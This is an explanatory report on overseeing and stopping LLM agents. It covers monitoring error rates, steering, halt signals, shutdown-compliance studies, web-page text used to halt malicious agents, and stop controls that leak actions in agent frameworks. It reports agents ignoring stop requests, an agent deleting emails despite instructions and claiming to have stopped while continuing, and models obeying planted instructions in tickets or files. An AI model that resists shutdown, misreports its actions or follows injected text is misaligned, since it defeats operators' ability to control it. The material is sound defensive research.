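A judge's verdicts are less dependable than a fixed rule's. As part of a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested its automated monitoring ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time, caught 8 every time, and caught the other 12 only on some attempts. A developer who tests a judge only once on each attack could get a very misleading result.

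Judges can also disregard facts they have been given. LeanGuard had a model review runs that its rules had already checked, then audited the 88 runs the model flagged. In 18 of them, the agent had activated roaming for a phone line that was abroad, which the policy allows. The judge had ignored the trusted record showing where the line was. Other flags were based on requirements that the formal policy did not contain. Some of those may point to gaps in the rules, so it is still worth having a person review a judge's disagreements.

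More context may not help either. When Dhodapkar and Pishori gave their judge the three most recent actions as well as the current one, it caught 22 violating runs instead of 20, but wrongly flagged 16 safe runs instead of 13. The sample is too small to establish a trend, and the labels put the judge at a disadvantage because the test could count a miss even when the judge correctly found nothing sensitive in an email.

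### Why most alarms can be false

A detector with 94.7% detection and 11.8% false alarms sounds accurate. In SafetyDrift's test it was, with 36 correct alarms out of 40, because more than half of the runs contained a violation. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 tickets and its agent drifts on only 2% of them:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 200 runs that drift | 189 | 11 |
| 9,800 runs that stay in scope | 1,156 | 8,644 |

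Only about one alarm in seven is correct. At two minutes each, staff would need 45 hours to review them all. The proportion of correct alarms falls as drift becomes rarer. OpenAI's simulated coding tasks produced about one higher-severity flag per 1,600 tasks for Astra. At that rate, 10,000 runs would contain about six cases, alongside almost 1,200 false alarms.

For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 11.8% to about 1.9%. Catching more drift would barely raise the share of correct alarms, because the detector already catches nearly all of it.

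It also matters whether a detector's error rate applies to runs or to calls. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls will flag about 18% of harmless twenty-call runs, if its errors are independent (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18).

Whether an alarm justifies an intervention depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With about six false alarms for every correct one, stopping the run makes sense only if a correct stop prevents more than six times the harm that a needless stop causes. A large payment to a stranger easily meets that threshold, but one extra order lookup probably doesn't.

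### Warnings that do not stop anything

An accurate alarm is useless if the host ignores it. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, Wang (2026) examined five common agent designs and frameworks: Reflexion, ReAct, Tree of Thoughts, AutoGen and LangChain. He reports that all five treat a model's critique of its own plan as advice, so when the model flags a step as dangerous, the controller records the warning and runs the step anyway. The designers added self-critique to improve the agent's work, so they had no reason to let it halt execution.

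To measure the effect, Wang planted a malicious step in an agent's plan and put it back whenever the agent revised the plan. He left the auditing model unchanged and varied only whether a warning ended the run, which amounts to changing one line of code. Ending the run cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 48.3% to 10.8%, and to between 0% and 2% for five commercial models. It also stopped at most 2% of 50 harmless tasks.

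The attack is hard to carry out because the attacker needs write access to the agent's plan. When Wang put the instructions in tool results instead, as the attacker does with the shop's ticket, only 1.8% of attacks succeeded even without enforcement. He also ran the five frameworks only with enforcement off, so the improvement was measured in his own set-up. The finding concerns self-critique, so it does not show that these frameworks ignore a separate permission check.

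Wang explains the results with a formula. If the auditor detects an attack with probability *p_d* and the host acts on the warning with probability *p_e*, the attack succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − *p_d* × *p_e*. The formula correctly implies that improving the auditor achieves nothing when *p_e* is zero, but it does not fit his numbers. With his estimate of 0.71 for *p_d*, at least 29% of attacks should succeed under full enforcement (*p_e* = 1), yet only 10.8% did. One likely reason is that the agent revises its plan several times, so the auditor gets more than one chance to detect the attack.

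Enforcement also fails when the host cannot parse the judge's verdict. On AgentDojo, Grok-4 still let 47.3% of attacks through with enforcement on, which Wang attributes to verdicts that his program could not parse. He trained a small model to interpret unclear verdicts, and the attack success rate in those cases fell from 15.0% with fixed parsing rules to 0.71%. For one type of unclear verdict, though, the trained model stopped every harmless task. A simpler solution is to restrict the judge to a few permitted answers and treat anything else as a refusal.

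The host can separate the detector from the decision to allow or deny an action, so that an operator can change either one independently. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for building and running agents, now does this with outside detectors. *Check Point announces integration with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Check Point's detector can plug into AgentCore Policy, where teams control what their agents may do. The detector returns its findings, and the policy layer allows or denies the action.

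### From a log entry to a kill

The host needs more than one response, since many alarms are false and some violations are minor. For the support agent, the shop might choose these:

| What the host notices | What it does |
|---|---|
| The agent reads a few more records than usual for this kind of ticket | Logs it for a weekly review |
| It requests an order outside the policy | Refuses the call |
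| It proposes a refund to an account from the ticket | Refuses the call and offers the account on the order |
| The judge finds a promise in an email that shop policy does not support | Holds the email for staff |
| After several refusals, the agent tries other routes to the same data | Kills the run |

Logging suits weak signals, such as a departure from a learned baseline. It doesn't prevent anything, but it gives staff the records they need to improve the rules. Refusing a call is appropriate when the call breaks a rule and is therefore definitely out of scope, and the rest of the run can continue.

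Holding a call for approval makes sense when the detector is unreliable and the action is hard to undo. The host stores the exact call and refuses it if nobody answers before a deadline. Every hold takes staff time and keeps a customer waiting, so operators should track how often they need one. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues propose measuring the share of consequential actions that an agent can complete without human approval. They argue that counting only completed tasks can make a defence with strict rules look worse than it is, because the count leaves out the human oversight the defence saves.

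Killing an agent stops its useful work along with its harmful work. The kill also has to stop actions already under way, which requires a gate that every side effect must pass through. The most serious signals should trigger a kill automatically, because an agent can do a lot of damage while a person reads an alert.

### Steering instead of killing

Offering the agent a permitted alternative, often called steering, is meant to prevent harm while still letting the agent finish its task. According to ETN, a Finnish technology publication, Check Point says the host should stop an agent immediately and automatically if an attacker has taken control of it. Check Point considers it far more common for an agent to pursue its task too persistently, and says the host should then block the dangerous action and suggest a safe one.

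In Check Point's experiments, steering prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and the agents completed almost as many tasks as with no security mechanism. ETN reports this without figures and notes that it was a research experiment, not a test of a commercial product. Check Point also has an interest in the outcome, so the claim needs independent support.

Some academic work also suggests that sending feedback to the agent can improve both safety and task completion. *ToolSafe* (2026) compares two ways to use the same detector. Ending the run when the detector found an injection greatly improved safety, but the agent completed noticeably fewer legitimate tasks. When the host returned the detector's feedback to the agent instead, both safety and task completion improved. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks how data moves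 between an agent's calls and checks these flows against written policies. When a call would break a policy, the host refuses it and sends the agent feedback specific to that policy. On AgentDyn, where other defences have lost much of their utility, no attack succeeded and the agent completed more tasks than it did without a defence.

Steering can also help an agent that has lost track of its goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports tests of a small supervising model that could plan the task beforehand, intervene during the run or review the result afterwards. Intervening helped most and took about one message per task. These tests measured the quality of the agent's answers, so they don't show that it stayed within its authorisation.

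The main risk is steering a run that was going well. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) replayed recorded runs up to a random step, inserted a steering message and let the agent continue. Every steering method it tested lowered the average score of runs that had originally succeeded. If six alarms in seven are false, most steering messages will go to runs that were going well. The signals that best predicted failure were also not the best at finding the step where the agent needed help. Steering is therefore safer after a fixed rule has refused a call than after a statistical alarm.

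Several vendors now offer drift detection for running agents. Airlock Digital's product checks an agent's actions on employees' computers. When it blocks an action, it can return an administrator's explanation or an alternative (Help Net Security, *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint*, 2026). The company says this gets the agent to the right outcome on its first retry.

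A refusal message should state what the agent may do without revealing a way around the rule. The model could infer from "Refunds over €20 need approval" that two refunds of €19 would go through. "This run may refund only the account on order O-7716" avoids this problem. The host should fill in such messages from fixed templates. If a judge writes them after reading the ticket, it may repeat the attacker's instructions, and the agent would then receive them in a message from the host. Any call the message suggests must pass the same checks as other calls.

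The host can't always tell whether an agent is under an attacker's control or just too persistent, but provenance labels can help. If the label shows that a proposed account came from the ticket, the host can safely offer the account on the order instead, because a refund there would be worthless to an attacker. If the model proposes the account from the ticket again, the host should kill the run and pass the ticket to a staff member.

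## Asking an agent to stop and forcing it to stop

An employee sees the support agent emailing the wrong customers and types "stop" into its chat window. If the host only adds that message to the model's context, it is a halt request, which the model may ignore. The host imposes a stop when it blocks all further tool calls, whatever the model proposes next.

Asking an agent to stop and forcing it to stop can look the same on screen. OpenClaw, an agent program that people control through chat, treats certain short messages, such as "stop" and "please stop", as commands to abort the task. This works only when the phrase is the whole message, so "please stop emailing those customers" would presumably reach the model as ordinary text.

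A model's reply is poor evidence that it has stopped. In *Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat*, a thread on the user forum of the coding tool Cursor, an agent wrote that it had stopped, then immediately went on running commands. According to a commentary in Fortune, Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to ensure that AI agents behave, had told her own agent not to act without her approval. It began deleting her emails anyway and carried on, despite her repeated instructions to stop, until she cut it off.

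*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) says that once the host accepts an imposed stop, no tool should start, no request should go to the model, open approval requests should lapse and sub-agents should stop too. Real stop controls often fall short of this, as *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found in several independently designed frameworks.

### The Recuse Signal

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measures how often models comply with a halt request. It proposes the Recuse Signal, a line of text that a server can send to any agent using it. The signal resembles robots.txt, the file listing pages on a website that crawlers should leave alone, and an agent can ignore it just as easily.

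The signal comes in four forms. `deny` is a request not to start, `throttle` is a request to slow down, `warn` is a caution for the agent to pass on, and `halt` is a request to stop work already under way. After a `halt`, the agent must issue no more commands, even if its task is unfinished, and should then report what it has done. The server puts the `halt` where the agent is already reading, for example at the end of a command's output.

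In the main test of `halt`, an agent had to check a live server's disk space, memory, load and busiest processes using read-only commands. After its first or second command, it received a `halt`, either in the command's output or as a message in the conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never stopped in a combined 40 runs. After the `halt`, they ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was roughly the rest of the job.

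The placement of the halt affected only whether the agents noticed it. Their final messages mentioned none of the 20 halts in command output, but all 20 in the conversation. When the halt was in the conversation, the agents tended to finish the checks, write their summary and then mention it. A person with a minute of harmless work left might do the same, and the study's measure does not distinguish this from ignoring the halt. The distinction would hardly matter to the shop, because two more calls could mean two more refunds.

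Munirathinam then repeated the command-output version with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which stopped in 16 of 20 trials (80%). GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. Gemini always completed the check when there was no `halt`, so it had not just finished early. With so few trials, Gemini's true stopping rate could be from 56% to 94%.

Two other experiments tested requests that an agent receives at login, before it has done any work. In the smaller one, every agent withdrew when it saw `deny`. When the agents were told in the system prompt that the server's owner had authorised the check, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five trials, but GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code still withdrew every time. Munirathinam considers this deference desirable, because it makes agents harder to mislead with false claims of authorisation. But it also means that text from a server can override the operator's instructions,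 as in prompt injection.

In the larger experiment, with 20 trials per model, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always withdrew on `deny`, while GPT-4o did so in 15 trials and Gemini in 11. Llama-3.3-70B rarely registered the notice. `throttle` had no measurable effect, and no agent passed a `warn` on to its operator.

Munirathinam concludes that stop requests are less effective once an agent has started its task. This is clearly true of the two OpenAI models. Gemini stopped more often mid-task than at login, though that difference could be chance. An operator who tests requests at only one of these points can't assume the model will respond the same way at the other.

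### A stop that works by construction

In the fourth experiment, Munirathinam also had the host act on the `halt`. An interceptor searched every tool result for the signal and ended the loop as soon as it appeared. On a simulated task with six models, this stopped all 120 runs. When the host left the decision to the models, they stopped in only 28 of 120 runs (23%). Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs, while the other five models, including the more recent Claude Sonnet 5, each stopped in at most 5 of 20.

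As Munirathinam acknowledges, the 120 of 120 result does not measure the model's behaviour. Once the interceptor finds the signal, the host never calls the model again, so the result would be the same whether or not the model would have obeyed.

As an engineering check, the trials show that the code recognised the signal in the tool results of six real models, including when a model made several calls at once, and that it did not stop any of the 60 runs that contained no `halt`. A scripted model could check most of this at lower cost. Comparing the 100% and 23% as success rates for two treatments would be misleading, because only the 23% depends on the models' behaviour.

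The interceptor also creates a weakness, because it acts on the signal wherever the text comes from. A customer could paste the line into the shop's contact form and end the run that handles the ticket. The same line in a product review that every run reads would shut down the whole support desk. The 60 runs contained only harmless tool output, so they did not test for this. A host should check the provenance envelope and accept stop orders only from a channel it has authenticated.

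### What newer models do

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, so their failure to stop reveals little about current models. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer ones. Each test cuts off a recording of an agent at work, inserts a request to stop and records the model's response. The tests used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources, six versions of the request and ten cut-off points, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models. The model could check the operator's signature on the request before responding.

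The models usually stopped. They failed to do so in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, 1.4% of tests on recorded sessions with real developers, and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. Without the signature check, failures were generally much more common. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2:

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
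|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

For the last column, the researchers hid a request to stop in a file or query result that the agent read during its task, so stopping was the wrong response. Only DeepSeek did reasonably well on both kinds of request. Gemini obeyed nearly all the genuine requests but also most of the planted ones. Fable 5 ignored all but one of the planted requests, but also almost a quarter of the genuine ones.

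It isn't clear how much the signature helped. In the version with the check, the researchers also told the models in advance about a trusted operator and added a note to each request saying it was signed. On Terminal-Bench 2, Sol verified the signature in only 6.9% of tests but almost always stopped. If the note was enough to make it stop, an attacker could write the same note. The researchers did not test planted requests with the check available. In any case, a host that can verify the operator's signature can stop the run without asking the model.

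Some models confirmed that the signature was genuine and still carried on, often to finish the task. A warning that the budget was nearly spent could make a model hurry to finish instead of stopping. After one such warning, which also told it to stop at once, Kimi wrote "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Without the signature check, most of the models that failed to stop kept working without refusing or asking for more time, so a host that watched only for refusals would miss them.

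Newer models aren't always better either. In a separate test, 19 models received a plain, unsigned instruction to stop. Fifteen ignored it at most 10% of the time, including Claude Opus 5, which never did, but Claude Sonnet 5 ignored it 44% of the time.

These tests cover only software work, and they use replayed sessions and block further commands, so they can't show whether a model that agreed to stop would have stayed stopped. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that most of the models in one prominent experiment provide evidence against widespread resistance.

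### Stopping an agent on someone else's host

Suppose a fraudster's agent is collecting personal details from the shop's website. The shop can't control the agent's host, but it controls the pages the agent reads. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that tests whether text on a web page can halt a malicious agent.

The benchmark contains 550 harmful requests, worded to get past a model's safety training, in eight categories that include harassment, misinformation and the collection of personal data. The agents work on simulated websites and always encounter the text on the second page they visit. Lee and colleagues tested four models, each in three set-ups: an ordinary text-based agent, one that could also see the pages, and one with a system prompt to ignore any signal to halt. They also tested an "uncensored" model, modified to remove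 its safety training.

The study compared four kinds of text: a direct command, a legal notice about computer crime, a string of characters optimised against another model, and AutoGuard. AutoGuard came from an automated search for text that would lead a model to conclude that its own task was illegitimate.

The first column of results below shows how often agents halted as soon as they reached the text, averaged over the 13 combinations of model and set-up. It excludes runs in which the agent refused the harmful request before reaching the text. The second column shows how often an agent running on GPT-5.2 completed harmless tasks with the same text on the page.

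| Text on the page | Malicious runs halted | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Direct command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The averages combine very different results. AutoGuard halted 98% of runs when the pages were visible to Grok-4.3, but the four texts halted an average of only 9% of runs with Gemma 4. AutoGuard's rate fell to 16% when the system prompt included an instruction to ignore such signals, which an attacker can add with almost no effort.

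Even these rates are upper bounds, because a real agent may never visit the page with the text, or its host may strip the text out. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once, and they measured whether the agent halted, not whether its harmful task would have succeeded.

The text also halts legitimate agents, which is a more basic problem. On the shop's website, it would turn away a customer's shopping assistant along with the fraudster's agent. Lee and colleagues suggest placing the text only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk exports. This limits the disruption, but the method is still prompt injection used for a good purpose, so better defences against injection would make it less effective. Requiring a login to see personal details would protect the shop's customers more reliably.

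### When a request is still worth sending

An imposed stop can interrupt a run partway through a task, for example after the shop's agent has issued a refund but before it has told the customer. A halt request gives the model a chance to finish tidily and explain what it has done, but it also gives the model time to do more harm.

The shop can avoid most of this risk by forcing the agent to stop first. The host blocks every further tool call, then calls the model one last time to ask for a report. Staff can compare the report with the host's log and send the missing email themselves. If the two disagree, staff should trust the log, since the model may claim to have stopped, or to have told the customer, when it has not.

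Leaving a job half done is sometimes worse than letting it finish, for example when an agent is moving a database to a new server. For such jobs, the operator can specify in advance a few clean-up calls that the agent may still make for a short time after a stop. Munirathinam's specification similarly lets an agent take the minimum step needed to leave things in a safe state. But if the operator suspects that an attacker controls the agent, the host should allow no clean-up calls.

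If the run resumes, the host should tell the model why it stopped. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a fault in which a stop closed an approval request and the host reported this to the model as "denied, do not retry". Given that message, the shop's agent could tell a customer that staff had rejected a refund when nobody had made a decision.

Sending the agent a correction, such as telling it to email only the customer on the order, isn't a dependable alternative to stopping the run. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) found that strong models still have difficulty when a user changes the task partway through long web-browsing jobs. The host should pause the run while staff add the new limit to its policy.

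Requests are most useful to someone who doesn't own the host. If the payments company notices strange activity by the shop's agent, it can't end the run. It can revoke the agent's credentials, but the agent may see only an unexplained error and look for a workaround. A `halt` can include a reason and an identifier, so both companies can later establish what the payments company asked for and when. The payments company should still block the calls on its own server, because it can't know which model the shop uses or whether that model will comply.

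The Homeland Security Newswire commentary *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends "stand-down drills", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer access any systems. It also recommends withholding access until the organisation is sure its agents will obey, but no number of successful drills can establish that. The access check is more useful because it tests something the host can enforce. The drills should include agents working as a team, because stopping one may leave the others running.

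## Why stop controls in agent frameworks let actions through

Many developers take the agent loop from a framework, a ready-made library with its own stop controls: a pause for human approval, a way to cancel a run, and time limits. The shop could use the approval pause for its refund rule. *Stop Means Stop*, a July 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Sajjad Khan, tests whether such controls stop actions in six open-source frameworks. In each framework, at least one control let an action through.

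### What an operator expects

Khan states the expectation as four clauses:

- B1: Between a pause for approval and the decision, no gated side effect of the run happens.
- B2: A rejected side effect never happens.
- B3: When a run resumes, each side effect happens at most once.
- B4: Once the caller has learned of a cancellation or timeout, no further side effect of the run happens.

A side effect counts as happening at its commit point, so a tool may keep computing after a stop if it never reaches that point. The clauses do not set a deadline for decisions or require the host to undo anything.

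None of the frameworks promises all of this in a specification. Khan infers it from the names of the controls and from the vendors' documentation, which encourages that reading. OpenAI tells developers in one guide that "the run pauses until you approve or reject it". *Human-in-the-loop*, OpenAI's page on the JavaScript version of its toolkit, calls the approval mechanism "run-wide", though this means that requests from nested agents also appear on the main run. A staff member who had read either page would be unlikely to expect the run to send an email while they were still deciding.

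For the tests, Khan wrote small programs that use no model and record each side effect in a log, so the log shows when each action happened and how often. These are the results:

| Framework | Another action runs while approval is pending | Finished action repeats on resume | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
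| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before execution | Not tested | Yes, on a worker thread | No, but it reports the timeout late |

CrewAI requests human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval step for an action to bypass. The other five frameworks failed the approval test. They represent four independent designs, because LangGraph.js is a JavaScript port of LangGraph.

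### An email goes out while the refund waits

Suppose the model proposes the refund and an email about it in the same reply:

```
10:00:00  The model proposes issue_refund and send_email
10:00:01  The host holds issue_refund and asks staff to approve it
10:00:01  The host runs send_email: "Your refund is on its way"
10:04:30  Staff reject the refund
```

The refund doesn't happen, but the customer now has a written promise of one. Staff could not have prevented this by deciding faster, because in Khan's tests the second action finished before the framework returned control to the code that could deliver a decision. B2 fails for the same reason, since the framework has already carried out half of the reply when staff believe they are rejecting all of it.

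LangGraph, for example, runs a workflow in rounds called supersteps. All steps that are ready start together, and the next round begins when they have finished. A request for approval keeps the next round from starting but doesn't stop the other steps in the current round.

Khan checked this on 1,000 random workflows, generated from fixed seeds so that anyone can repeat the test. Each had three to eight steps, including one approval and one to three actions. All 577 actions scheduled in the same round as the approval ran during the pause. None of the 331 actions scheduled for later rounds on other branches ran, and neither did any of the 363 that came after the approval on its own branch. In LangGraph, the shop can therefore avoid sending the email too early by placing that step after the approval instead of in the same round.

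The other designs run work in parallel in different ways. LlamaIndex distributes events, Microsoft's framework passes messages along several branches, and OpenAI's runs the tool calls from one model reply at the same time. The same failure occurs in all of them. This is the most solid result in the preprint because it doesn't depend on any model or choice of task.

The failure may not always be a fault. The shop requires approval for refunds but not for emails, and B1 protects only "gated" side effects, so on a strict reading an email may go out at any time. Khan's tests count any side effect during the pause, which is closer to how staff would understand "the run pauses". But a developer may have good reasons to let unrelated work continue while someone decides about a refund.

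The documentation for at least one framework outside the six, Strands Agents, warns that all tools running concurrently will execute even when one of them interrupts the run. A developer can instead interrupt either a single call or the entire batch before any of it runs. The second option seems to suit the shop, which could hold the whole batch whenever it contains a refund.

### A resumed run repeats an action

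An approval can also come in the middle of a step that has already done something:

```
10:00:00  A step emails the customer: "We are reviewing your refund"
10:00:01  The same step asks staff to approve the refund
10:04:30  Staff approve it
10:04:31  The step starts again from the top and sends the email again
10:04:32  The step issues the refund
```

LangGraph saves its state between steps, so a step that pauses halfway has to start again from the beginning. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, says in its documentation that any code before the interruption runs again. Sending the same email twice is only a nuisance, but if a shop's agent had already paid one refund before pausing to ask about another, it would pay the first one twice.

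In Khan's 1,000 workflows, the step containing the approval ran again every time, while completed actions in other steps ran only once. Developers can therefore avoid most repeats by putting only the approval request in that step, or by placing every side effect after the request.

They cannot easily write code that notices a resume and skips the email. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a thread on LangChain's forum, a developer asked for a supported way to detect one. The answer was that there isn't one and that the repeat is intentional. LangGraph does set an internal flag, but it also sets that flag when it retries a failed step, so the flag does not reliably mean that a person has just approved something. (The person who answered may not speak for LangChain.)

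Microsoft's and OpenAI's frameworks passed this test because they store the results of completed work with the paused run. LlamaIndex passed too, but only for steps that had finished. According to LlamaIndex, a step that was still running when the program saved its state will run again from the beginning, so developers must make its side effects safe to repeat. If they don't, a framework marked "No" in the table could still send a second email.

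Crashes are harder to handle than approvals. Lecture slides from UT Austin give the example of a program that creates something through an outside service. If the program records its intention first and then crashes, the record may describe something that doesn't exist. If it creates the thing first and crashes before recording the result, repeating the request without checking creates a duplicate. The slides call exactly-once execution impossible because no single transaction can cover both the program and the service. B3 requires only at-most-once execution. A host could satisfy it by never retrying, but then some customers would never get their refunds. To retry safely, the host needs an idempotency key that the payment service recognises.

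LangGraph's strictest setting for saving state, "sync", may not prevent repeated actions after a crash either. According to LangChain's documentation, this setting writes every checkpoint before LangGraph continues. But Khan reported to the project that LangGraph hands the record of a completed task and the next checkpoint to the same thread pool without fixing which it saves first. After a crash at the same point, one machine repeated the action and another did not. Khan says several other developers reproduced the repeated action on different operating systems, which makes this one of the few findings in the preprint with outside confirmation.

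### An action lands after cancellation

Now suppose that staff have approved the refund, then spot the wrong account number and press stop:

```
10:00:00  The host starts issue_refund on a worker thread
10:00:02  Staff press stop
10:00:02  The host reports the run as cancelled
10:00:05  The worker thread completes the refund
```

Python frameworks often run ordinary, blocking code on a separate thread so that it doesn't hold up the main loop. Cancellation makes the loop stop waiting for the thread, but the thread keeps running. All five Python frameworks let the action through when Khan tested them with blocking tools. Cancellation worked with asynchronous tools, which regularly hand control back to the main loop, in the three Python frameworks Khan tested that way: LangGraph, Microsoft's and OpenAI's. LangGraph.js failed even with asynchronous tools, because JavaScript cannot interrupt a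 promise, its object for a pending result.

So the same stop button can work for one of the shop's tools and fail for another, depending on how each tool is written. Staff could not see this difference on their screen.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* provides separate evidence from a different host. When the operator interrupted a 30-second command, the host immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and completed its side effect in all three trials. The paper also describes an approval request that stays on screen after a stop. If someone then clicks "Allow", the step runs.

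Stopping a run from outside can also cause an action to repeat. In another LangChain forum thread, *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution*, someone answering CxyZyr knew of no official way to hard-stop a running LangGraph workflow. They advised against cancelling from outside, because LangGraph reruns the interrupted step when the workflow resumes. In the shop's case, the worker thread could pay the refund after the stop, and the resumed step could pay it again in the same run.

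### An action lands after a timeout

A time limit is a stop that nobody has to press. It can fail in the same way:

```
10:00:00  The host calls issue_refund with a limit of 30 seconds
10:00:30  The host reports a timeout
10:00:41  The payment goes through
10:00:45  The model reads that the refund failed and proposes it again
```

The false report does more harm than the late payment because it invites a second payment. Unless the second refund carries the same idempotency key as the first or exceeds the run's refund limit, only the staff member who must approve it can stop it, and they would see that the first refund apparently failed.

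The frameworks differ more on this test than on any other. In LangGraph, LangGraph.js and Microsoft's framework, the action took effect after the reported timeout. The tested releases of LangGraph (the Python version) and Microsoft's framework have no time limit for a run, so Khan had to impose one from the surrounding program, and the failure is partly due to that common workaround. CrewAI reports the timeout only after the late action has taken effect. This makes its report less misleading, but the limit does not stop the action, and the caller waits past the deadline.

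OpenAI's framework stops asynchronous tools at the deadline and raises an error if a developer tries to set a time limit on a synchronous one. This looks like the best of these designs, because the developer learns that the limit won't work while building the agent rather than after a customer has received two refunds.

Khan ranks the approval leak as the most serious of the four failures because it defeats the purpose of an approval when an action is irreversible. The order may well be different for the shop, because a repeated refund costs it money and a premature email is only embarrassing. Repeats, late refunds and false timeouts can also happen without unusual behavior from the model, whereas the approval leak occurs only when two actions run at the same time.

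### The contrast with Temporal

Temporal fixed one of the failures when Khan ran the same four tests on it. It is a widely used durable-execution engine, software built to carry long-running programs through crashes, which makes it an obvious replacement for the framework's loop.

Temporal keeps a journal of completed activities, its term for steps that interact with outside systems. When it resumes a program, it reads the results of those activities from the journal instead of running them again. In the test, Khan shut down the worker during an approval and had a new worker replay the full history. The earlier action still happened only once.

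The approval leak remained, because an action on a parallel branch still ran while the workflow reported that it was waiting for a decision. Nothing in Temporal's documentation implies that such an action would be held, so Khan does not count this as a broken promise.

Cancelling a Temporal activity worked only if the activity sent heartbeats, regular signals that it is still running, because it learns of a cancellation through them. The activity that sent heartbeats stopped in time, but an otherwise identical one without them completed its action after the caller had seen the cancellation. Actions also took effect after timeouts, as the documentation says they can. Moving to Temporal would keep a shop from sending duplicate emails when a run resumes, but the shop would still need another way to hold an email while a refund awaits approval.

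### How often models trigger the approval leak

The tests so far show what the frameworks allow, but in a loop that runs tool calls in parallel, the approval leak also requires a model to propose several calls in one reply. To measure how often models do this, Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two harmless lookups, and ran each task 100 times per model. He counted the replies that combined the consequential call with a lookup.

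How often models produced the combination depended heavily on the task. GPT-4o produced it in 75 of 100 runs of a clean-up task but never on a transfer task, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced it in 34. The rate also varied with the service used to reach the model. Llama 3.3 almost never combined calls through OpenRouter, which relays requests to many providers, but through another provider it did so in 8% of the runs that counted. Behavior measured through one provider may therefore not hold through another.

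For a live test, Khan took the three tasks most likely to provoke the pattern and connected the models to a real LangGraph workflow. He also gave four models a support ticket with a planted instruction to issue a refund, much like the one in the shop's late-parcel ticket:

| Model | Combined calls, ten tasks | Leaks, three provoking tasks | Combined calls, planted refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 of 300 | 95 of 100 |
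| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 of 300 | 19 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 of 300 | 7 of 100 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not run | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0 of 300 | Not run |

The consequential action ran during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 live runs. This happened every time a model combined the calls, including with all 121 planted refunds. When Khan repeated the runs with SoundGate, a separate gate he built to prevent this, no consequential action ran during the pause.

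These numbers are much weaker evidence than they look, because the workflow puts the request for approval on one branch and the consequential action on a parallel branch. A shop would put the approval on `issue_refund` itself. If the model then proposed a refund together with an order lookup, the refund would wait and only the harmless lookup would run. In Khan's workflow, the refund runs because nothing on its own branch holds it. The 215 leaks therefore measure how often models combined two calls, since the wiring let the action through whenever they did. Khan partly concedes this, writing that the 100% rate is close to what the scheduling predicts and that the open question is how often models produce the pattern.

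The planted refund shows that text in a ticket can make some models propose several calls at once, so a shop should not rely on its model's tendency to propose one call at a time. It has the same limitation, though, since it doesn't show that an attacker can get a refund past an approval attached to the refund.

Two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, also account for 189 of the 215 leaks.

Khan also looked at tasks he had not written, and the pattern did not appear. On τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer-service tasks, GPT-4o and Claude proposed 71 sets of calls that included a consequential one. None combined it with a harmless lookup. The models tended to gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time.

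In a worse variant, GPT-4o proposed two or more consequential actions at once. This happened in 9 of its 52 sets, and never with Claude. It is closer to the shop's problem, because a refund and an email are both consequential and only one needs approval. In a further test, Khan gave GPT-4o five tasks that each called for two consequential actions, such as deploying software and notifying a colleague. It proposed both in a single reply in all 500 runs.

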